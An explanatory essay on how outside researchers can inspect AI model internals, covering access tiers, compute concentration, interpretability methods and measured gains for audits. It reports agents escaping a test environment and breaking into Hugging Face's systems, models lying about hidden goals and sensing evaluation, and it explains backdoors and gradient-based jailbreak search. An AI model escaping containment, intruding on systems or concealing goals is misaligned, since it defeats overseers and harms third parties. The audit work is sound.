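# How outside researchers can inspect AI model internals without relying on a few owners of compute

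## What model internals are and what stops outsiders from inspecting them

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. Most people send text to the model and receive text back through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program send requests to another. That is enough for many purposes, but some safety questions are hard to settle from the text alone, such as whether a model is lying or has a harmful ability that it rarely shows. Researchers studying these questions often want to examine the model's internals, which are its weights and the values it computes between input and output. But the developer may refuse to give outside researchers access, and a large model needs more computing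 hardware than most of them own.

### From prompt to answer

It helps to follow a single prompt through a model, such as the sample request for the capital of France in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a documentation page for software developers.

The software first splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A short, common word is usually one token, while a longer word is split into several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". There is little to hide at this stage because the API user wrote the question.

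Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Every layer does arithmetic on them with its own share of the weights and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that come out of the layers are the activations, which change from one question to the next while the weights stay the same. Changing only a few activations can reverse the meaning of the output. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the opening words "The truth is the" and forced three activations in one layer to a high value. The model then produced a word like "lie" instead of "truth". A user of an ordinary commercial API can neither see nor change these values.

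After its last layer, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where z is the logit and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. In an invented example that ignores all other tokens, "Paris" has a logit of 5, "Lyon" 3 and "the" 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A sampling algorithm picks one token, most likely "Paris". The software appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

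An API user always sees the token the model outputs, but whether they also see the token probabilities depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the settings allowed in a request differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that gpt-5-chat-latest would not return the probabilities, though this was a single informal test on a model that is no longer new. Rare behaviour is harder to measure without them, because a token with a probability of one in a thousand appears only about once in a thousand tries, whereas the logits give its probability on the first try.

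Many current models also write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens from the same loop. The blog post *what is reasoning* describes how, in OpenAI's gpt-oss, a marker in the output lets other software route these tokens into a separate stream. The developer decides what users get from that stream. OpenAI counts the reasoning tokens and charges for them but does not show them. In one sample record, they make up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Users can request a short summary of the reasoning, which the sample reply to the question about France includes along with the answer. Google also offers summaries of what it calls raw thoughts. In the interface that Anthropic's *Thinking* describes, a second model writes the summary, many models return an empty field unless the user asks for a summary, and no setting returns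 the raw text. Requests to include the reasoning in the visible answer may be refused.

Such an exchange never includes the weights themselves or the gradients. A gradient measures how much an output, or a loss (a score for how far the output is from the desired one), would change if an input, an activation or a weight changed slightly. Computing it requires running the model forwards and then working backwards through the layers. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, but a researcher can also compute them without changing the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough memory can run the model and obtain its activations, logits, gradients and raw chain of thought.

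### Three categories of access

Auditors sort these possibilities with a scheme that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopted from software testing. Black-box access lets a person only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access means seeing or changing some of the internals, and white-box access means seeing and changing all of them. The paper adds an intermediate case, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. This case matters a good deal for closed models. The paper puts access to documents, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

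The boundaries between the categories are not fixed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three names but puts some of the boundaries in different places.

| What the outsider can do | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answers | black-box | black-box |
| Read the raw chain of thought | not listed | black-box |
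| Read token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box |
| Read some activations | grey-box | grey-box |
| Train the model further on one's own data | de facto white-box or white-box | grey-box |
| Compute gradients | de facto white-box or white-box | white-box |
| Copy the weights | white-box only | not listed |

An evaluator who reads the raw chain of thought thus sees something that paying customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not, yet the newer scheme still classes this as black-box access. The two papers also put fine-tuning, which is further training on one's own data, in different categories. So a reader learns little from being told only that an auditor had "grey-box access". Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors have to disclose their access and methods before anyone can interpret the results, and the table supports that conclusion.

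Whether an outsider can get white-box access depends first on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access. A closed model runs only on machines that its developer controls or approves. OpenAI has models of both kinds. Its open-weight model, gpt-oss, emits its raw chain of thought, while its hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

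### Who the outsiders are, and what they want to do

Academics want to know how models work and usually want to publish what they find. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test new models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar testing for the state. Commercial auditors are the least established of these groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of for-profit and non-profit auditors who would see confidential material and use it to verify AI companies' safety claims, much as accountants verify companies' books.

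Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators with special arrangements often still have only black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought added. Limited access also stops some research from being done, and a survey of published audits would not show this. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and surveyed the literature, and found that people drop certain projects because they cannot get access to a suitable model, including projects on behaviour that only the most capable systems show.

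"Access" to a model can mean being able to use it, for example to write code for an experiment, or being able to study the model itself, and this ambiguity has caused some confusion. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum essay, is mainly about use. It argues that safety researchers outside the leading companies will fall behind if the best models stay in-house or reach them months late. One commenter on the essay separates the two aims and writes that, for studying models, it matters much more to have interfaces for fine-tuning and for reading internals, and to be able to write the beginning of the model's reply oneself. Another points out that a statement that METR has "access" to a model could mean either thing.

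Using a model and studying its internals can be entirely separate. A laboratory with an unlimited budget for API calls might never see one activation, while a researcher with a complete copy of an old open-weight model can study every number in it without wanting its help with anything. Earlier release, lower prices and fewer refusals make models easier to use, but they don't help anyone inspect the internals.

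### Permission and compute

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name two obstacles, a lack of transparent access to models and a lack of computational resources. Either can exist without the other.

Nobody needs permission to download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and inspect them. The model has 405 billion weights. In the usual 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill about 810 gigabytes. A high-end graphics processor (GPU) common in research at the time holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes eleven of them, and storing activations during an experiment takes more memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a figure of one terabyte for a model with 530 billion weights, and add that the researcher must also make the experiment work across several machines, which is an engineering job in itself.

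They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open-weight models had come out. This evidence is only suggestive. Small models are quicker to experiment on and good enough for some questions, so part of the gap between the models studied and the best ones available may reflect a sensible choice. The survey is also from 2024, and the team behind it was building a service to close that gap, though this interest doesn't affect the memory figures.

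The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs, and researchers send their experiments to it over the internet. This largely solves the compute problem for the models it hosts. But NDIF cannot host a closed model, however many GPUs it has, because the developer has not handed over the weights.

Developers have reasons to restrict access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list trade secrets and the privacy of personal data, and note that people have used even ordinary API access to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data and train copycat models. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), each stronger form of access brings an auditor with enough resources closer to rebuilding the whole system. On this view, the access that makes an inspection scientifically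 valuable also makes it commercially dangerous, so we shouldn't expect developers to grant it merely because outsiders explain their purposes better.

### Concentrated compute

Compute means processors, memory and the time to run them. Compute for inspection is concentrated if a few developers or cloud firms own every machine on which a given model can be inspected. Access then depends on those owners as well as on cost, because they can decide who inspects the model, with which methods and for how long. They can limit research without explicitly forbidding it. For example, an interface that returns activations but not gradients rules out some methods, and a one-week booking rules out any study that takes a month.

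Concentration in this sense depends on whether a model can run elsewhere, not on who holds a large share of the world's chips. If one host turns away a researcher studying an open-weight model, the researcher can look for another host or rent machines, so the owners of compute have power only to the extent that hardware is scarce. A closed model, by definition, can't be run elsewhere. Permission and hardware then become a single obstacle, because the party that could refuse permission also owns or approves the machines.

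A recent inquiry at OpenAI shows that a model's owner can restrict outside researchers even when it has plenty of compute. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three researchers carried out what Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions that the parties had agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers were investigating an incident, not examining activations or weights, but an owner that doesn't let outsiders prompt a model is unlikely to let them inspect its layers.

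Security is a serious argument against giving outsiders copies of the weights. A thief needs only a copy of the weights to run the model, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Each additional site that holds the weights must be guarded and has its own staff who can make mistakes, so a few well-defended sites may be safer than many ordinary ones. Charnock and colleagues take this danger seriously and point to arrangements that keep the weights on the developer's servers, with outsiders working either through an API or at the developer's premises.

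This argument is about where to keep the weights, and it leaves open who should choose the inspectors and their questions. De facto white-box access is an attempt to separate these decisions by keeping the weights in one guarded place while people elsewhere choose the experiments. The separation is unlikely to be perfect, because a site's security depends partly on someone there screening the people who enter and the code they run. Whoever does the screening has some say over the research.

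## What each inspection method needs to read or change

Whoever guards a model's weights has to decide which operations an outsider may run on it. Some inspection methods only read activations, others overwrite them while the model runs, and a few change the weights.

### Early arguments for access

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on outputs alone in 2024. They point out that there are far too many possible prompts to test, so an evaluator has to guess which ones matter and will miss faults with unusual triggers. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, such as a certain phrase. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't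 match the reasoning that produced the answer.

The main example in this argument for white-box access is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations in which a model didn't pander to conservatives or liberals, as evidence that it doesn't. If no classifier could tell the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence. But an auditor will probably rarely get this result, because a capable model is likely to represent a user's stated politics whether or not it panders. The auditor would then still have to find out whether the model uses the information. The example therefore shows that black-box tests leave gaps that white-box methods may not fill.

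Bucknall and Trager had carried out their survey and interviews a year earlier to find out what access researchers wanted. For the survey, they collected safety papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, added papers that cited them, and kept the 66 that met their relevance criteria. For each paper, they recorded which models it studied, how the researchers reached those models and which forms of access they used. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used open-source models and two used a mixture. None of the 25 relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 evaluation papers did.

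Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Those who evaluated models could do much of their work with prompts and outputs, preferably with fine-tuning as well. For interpretability, one interviewee said, "you'd need everything". The sample leans towards the interests of the five organisations, but the contrast between the two fields is large. Bucknall and Trager still left reading and changing internals out of the research API they recommended in 2023, because the values were sensitive and the methods immature. Some of the methods below are newer than that recommendation.

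### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer and one token and returns a number between 0 and 1. The activations usually come from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. The formula is

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and w is the probe's list of weights, one for each activation. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its corresponding weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts it to a score s between 0 and 1. To find w and b, a researcher labels examples, say y = 1 for lies and y = 0 for honest replies, then adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, to minimize the average of −y log(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − s).

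A real model has thousands of activations per token, but this example uses three so that the sum can be done by hand. Let h = (2, 1, −1), and suppose training gave w = (1, −1, 2) and b = 0.5. Then w·h = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, and adding b gives −0.5. The score is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, so the probe rates the reply as more likely honest than not.

Probes can pick up differences that the text doesn't show. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having a hidden goal. Only one had been given the goal in training, so its denials were lies and the other's were true. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 50%. The probe was a small neural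 network that read several layers and tokens, but it needed the same kind of access as a linear probe.

A high score may reflect something that merely accompanied the lies in the training examples. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data largely fixed this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The direction w also isn't unique. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) removed one direction after another and found between 20 and nearly 100 that encoded deception, depending on the model.

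A probe needs at least read access to activations, but Bucknall and Trager point out that a host could train the probe without showing the activations to the researcher. Without a willing host, researchers sometimes probe a substitute model. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed transcripts from Gemini, a closed Google model, through the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The probe for false statements reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the positive cases at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. The probe also can't reveal anything that Gemini computed but left out of the transcript, because it measures how GLM processes Gemini's text.

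### Steering

Steering changes an activation while the model runs, and the rest of the computation continues from the changed value. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets how far to move the activation in that direction. A common way to find v is to take the average activation on prompts that show some trait and subtract the average on prompts that don't.

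In the example above, let v = w and α = 0.5. The new activation is (2, 1, −1) + 0.5 × (1, −1, 2) = (2.5, 0.5, 0). This makes w·h = 2.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2. Adding b gives 2.5, and the score rises from 0.38 to 0.92. Adding a positive multiple of w always raises w·h, so the researcher learns only from what the later layers do with the altered activation, not from the higher score. If the model starts to lie, the direction has some influence on lying. If its replies don't change, the probe may have found a direction that accompanies lying without causing it.

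*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests that outside evaluators steer a model towards traits such as caution and measure how its output probabilities shift. Steering requires write access to activations, and usually read access to find the steering vector. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction changes the output, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random vector. Even when steering works, it doesn't show what the direction represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a belief, a record of the instructions and a mere tendency towards one output would all respond to steering in the same way.

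### Activation patching

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" (run A) and "The capital of Italy is" (run B). The researcher saves the activation at one layer and token of run A, then repeats run B with the saved value in the same place. Let m be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

(m_patched − m_B) / (m_A − m_B)

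where the subscripts show which run m comes from. If m is 4 in run A, −4 in run B and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. That one activation was enough to carry run B three quarters of the way to the other answer. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the model holds the information that separates the two prompts.

This method has several variants. In ablation, the researcher sets part of the model to zero or to its average value and checks what the model can no longer do. Path patching follows the effect along a particular route between components. Attribution patching replaces the many separate runs with an estimate, (h_A − h_B)·g, where h_A and h_B are the activations in the two runs and g is the gradient of m with respect to h in run B. It takes less compute, but it needs gradients and is only approximate.

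A patched run mixes two computations and may put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. When a researcher removes a component, others can take over its function, which makes an important component look unimportant. A map made from one pair of prompts may not hold for another pair.

Patching needs software that can read and write activations, but the researcher doesn't have to see the values. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could map a model's parts this way "without actually knowing exactly what the numbers are". Another objected that the maps would still reveal the number and size of those parts.

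### Gradients for attribution and attack

Gradient-based attribution estimates which parts of a prompt pushed the model towards its answer. Let y be the logit of the answer and x_i the list of numbers that represents token i as it enters the model. A common score for the token is x_i·(∂y/∂x_i), where ∂y/∂x_i is the gradient of y with respect to x_i. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using such scores to look for discrimination, for example by checking whether sensitive attributes consistently rank high in a model's decisions. The scores can mislead because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a word that matters a great deal can still have a gradient near zero if its effect has levelled off.

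A gradient-based attack searches for a prompt that makes the model fail. The researcher picks a harmful reply as the target and defines the loss as L = −log p(target | prompt), which is small when the model is likely to give that reply. The software uses the gradient of L to find token swaps that might lower the loss, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting prompts are often gibberish that a human tester would never think of.

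A latent-space attack adds a small change δ to the activations instead of changing the prompt, choosing δ to lower L while keeping its size below a fixed limit. Casper and colleagues argue that some faults, including backdoors, are easier to find this way. But perhaps no prompt could produce the altered activations, so the attack may expose a fault that never occurs in use. With either method, a failed search doesn't show that the model is safe.

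Both attacks need gradients, and the latent-space version also needs write access. Outsiders without gradients can build an attack on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that this approach produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now old models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering require the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that looks for recurring patterns in activations without being told what to find. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from f:

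f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

The autoencoder learns the tables of numbers W_e and W_d and the lists b_e and b_d. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Σ|f_i| adds up the entries of f, which penalises using many of them at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Training usually keeps the columns of W_d at a fixed length, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_d. Each entry of f is called a feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction in the model's activations.

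The autoencoder's training loss doesn't reward features people can understand, so a person or, often, another language model has to read the texts that activate a feature most and write a label for it. Šekrst and Geld point out that labels are usually tested by how well they predict when the feature is active, which can't distinguish what the feature does from something correlated with it, so a label may fail on new data. The autoencoder's copy of the model's activations is also imperfect, and the features leave out whatever it fails to rebuild.

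Changing a feature is a better test than labelling it. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a transcoder, a related network that imitates the model's computation instead of copying its activations. But the researchers measured the effect in the original model's answer, so the result does not depend entirely on the transcoder.

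Training an autoencoder requires reading a very large number of activations, and testing its features requires writing them.

### Descriptions in plain language

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model under study. They fine-tuned it on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions and the task of predicting nearby text from an activation. To ask a question, the researcher writes a prompt with placeholder tokens and adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

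h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length, so v is scaled to the length of h before the addition. This step steers the oracle. In one test, the researchers used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time. They could also subtract a model's activations before fine-tuning from those after it and ask the oracle what had changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The question is asked with the two options in both orders to cancel any preference for the one named last.

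A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in text without needing a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation h into a text z, and a shortened copy to turn z back into an activation, AR(z). Training reduces the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖² over many activations. Their autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

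Fluent descriptions are easy to trust too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was reading, and that training did not reduce how often this happened. Broad themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens. Šekrst and Geld object to the training goal because a sentence can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. This objection seems right, so the steering result counts for more than the quality of the reconstruction.

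Oracles have related weaknesses. Their answers don't indicate how confident they are, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in an activation, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the description adds nothing to what a model could work out from the original prompt. A fair test therefore compares the oracle with a second model that sees only the prompt.

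As described here, both methods need more than read access, because someone has to fine-tune copies of the model. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, could include the closed Claude Haiku 3.5 in their study.

### Fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models may still be able to fulfil them. To check, an evaluator trains the model further on a small set of prompts and good answers. Each training step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L, where the loss L is the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over the examples, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The evaluator then tests the altered model on new tasks of the same kind. Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

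To test for an ability by fine-tuning, a researcher needs only a service that accepts training examples and allows queries to the altered model, without access to gradients or weights. It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered the ability or taught it. Success after a few dozen examples is stronger evidence that the ability was already there than success after a million. Training a weaker model on the same examples gives a useful comparison. A failure may only mean that the evaluator chose poor examples or settings, so Bucknall and Trager ask developers to disclose how their fine-tuning services work.

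### Studying the weights directly

The methods so far all run the model on some input, but a researcher can also analyse the weights alone. For example, subtracting one version's weights from the next version's shows where training changed the model most. Another technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites a table of weights W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they produce, and Σ lists how much W scales each input direction.

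Reading the weights could in principle reveal a behaviour that no test prompt happens to trigger. But the weights alone don't show which inputs occur in practice, and a large change in them may have little effect on behaviour. Researchers have worked out how some very small models function in this way, but the ordinary layers of a large model are much harder to decompose. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said of interpretability in 2023 that "all the techniques are based on activations". The newer methods described here also work mainly on activations, so withholding the weights limits researchers less than it might seem.

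### What researchers can do without the weights

The table shows the minimum access each method needs, whether researchers have that access themselves or a host's software uses it on their behalf. Reading the chain of thought and measuring token probabilities are included for comparison. "Helps" marks access that improves the result or helps to check it.

| Method | Chain of thought | Logits | Read activations | Write activations | Gradients | Fine-tuning | Copy of weights |
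|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Measuring token probabilities | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Linear probe | – | – | yes | helps | – | – | – |
| Steering | – | helps | helps | yes | – | – | – |
| Activation patching | – | helps | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Gradient-based attribution | – | helps | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Attack through the prompt | – | helps | – | – | yes | – | – |
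| Latent-space attack | – | helps | helps | yes | yes | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | – | – | yes | helps | – | – | – |
| Activation oracle | – | – | yes | yes, in the oracle | – | yes | – |
| Natural language autoencoder | – | – | yes | yes, in one copy | – | yes | – |
| Fine-tuning for hidden abilities | – | helps | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Direct study of weights | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

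Only the last method needs a copy of the weights, and even then a host could run the analysis and return a summary. With the other methods, the weights can stay on the host's machines while the researcher receives scores, maps, descriptions or altered replies.

A fixed interface can shut out methods invented after it was built. A service designed in 2023 around a fixed list of methods might have offered probes and patching, but its designers could hardly have planned for activation oracles, which send activations from one copy of a model into another. Bucknall and Trager's catalogue of access includes a more general option, in which researchers insert their own calculations into the running model. They can then try a new method without waiting for the host to add it, but the host has to run outsiders' code next to the weights.

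## How much access to internals improves an audit

Running outsiders' code next to a model's weights creates a risk for whoever guards them, so the case for allowing it depends on how much it improves audits. Some researchers have measured this by training detectors with different levels of access and comparing their scores. Others have planted a fault in a model to see which auditors find it. There is also evidence that some models can tell when they are being tested, and their outputs may then mislead an auditor who sees nothing else.

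### Access, data and compute measured together

Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made the most systematic comparison of access levels. They argue that the debate over access ignores two other things an auditor may lack, data and compute, so they varied all three. Access ranged from the model's output alone, to its logits or token probabilities, to its hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries and compute by the number of adjustable parameters in the auditor's probe, which leaves out the compute needed to run the audited model.

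For each combination of access, queries and probe parameters, Goyal and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. They repeated this 64 times with different random choices. Let P(a, n, p) be the best score they found with access a, n queries and p probe parameters. A level curve joins combinations with the same P, like a contour line on a map. If a level curve slopes on a chart of access against queries, an auditor can give up some access, make more queries and do equally well. Goyal and colleagues then call the two resources fungible. If the curve runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the score, so they can't make up for missing access. P is only a lower bound on the achievable score, because another method might score higher with the same resources.

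The first task was to measure fairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which gives a yes or no answer from five numbers, one of them marking which of two groups a person belongs to. The fairness gap is

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

so a classifier that says yes to 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The score was the average distance between the auditor's estimate and the true gap. A larger probe reduced this error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is what one would expect, since the gap is a property of the outputs and an auditor can measure it by collecting more of them.

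The other two tasks used AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing gives 0.5. If two dishonest examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the dishonest example scores higher in three of the four dishonest-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most lies at a strict threshold, as the AgentDecept probe did.

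The second task was to catch a developer who receives an auditor's query x but secretly runs the model on a different input and returns that response. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitutes close to x that reversed the model's answer but kept about the same confidence. With only the yes or no answer, the probe scored 0.50 however much data it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and all probe sizes, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it holds details of the input that later layers discard. Together, these gains raised the average score to only about 0.69, partly because the average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which did little better than guessing. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and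 a larger probe rarely helped.

How much access to internals helps an audit depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence, an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the logit alone. The developer they simulated reported real activations for the wrong input. A more careful developer would be harder to catch, and they did not test one that invents activations to fit the query.

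### Detecting lies in language models

The third task is the closest to a real audit. It used four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and conversations from the Liars' Bench dataset. In each conversation, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A false answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. The table shows the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

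| What the probe can read | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor with only the reply text needs 1,800 transcripts to reach a score of 0.85. Adding the token probabilities reduces that to 560, about two thirds fewer. On average, more transcripts could not make up for a lack of access to the hidden layers. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer.

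Across all settings, the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. That layer matters most to an auditor with little data. For the largest probe, it added 0.20 with 100 transcripts and 0.08 with 3,000. Probe size made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a linear probe, did about as well as the best neural network.

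The averages hide large differences between models. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.98, against 0.88 for 3,000 transcripts without it. On Mistral, the scores were 0.85 and 0.88, so more data did make up for the missing layer. Scores on Mistral also kept improving with deeper layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on results from Qwen would probably set the wrong one for Mistral.

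This experiment may exaggerate the value of internals. The lies are false answers to simple factual questions. In one, Llama calls Bishkek a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. Anyone who knows the capital of Kyrgyzstan could spot this from the reply, and so could another language model. But the probe received the text only as compressed word counts, which discard word order. A good black-box auditor would probably beat the scores in the first row.

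The hidden layers also had an unfair advantage. Goyal and colleagues replayed each conversation through the model with its system prompt, but gave the probe only the activations from the user's message and the reply. They acknowledge that these activations may still contain traces of the instruction to lie, so some of the 0.13 may come from detecting the instruction rather than the lie. But the 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements, so the study doesn't show to what extent more varied data could replace access.

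### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

An auditor of a real model doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested their trained probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lie from the same dataset. In one, the user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely denies knowing it. In another, the user asks for the answer as a single letter, and the model gives a different letter from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In a third, the model claims a trait opposite to the one it usually claims, such as being selfish instead of supportive.

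The table gives the results for 3,000 transcripts, averaged over probe sizes. With every layer, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the others.

| Kind of lie | Model | Reply text only | All levels of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denies knowing the answer | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| Denies knowing the answer | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
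| Chooses a wrong letter | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Chooses a wrong letter | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Chooses a wrong letter | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Misdescribes itself | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Misdescribes itself | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

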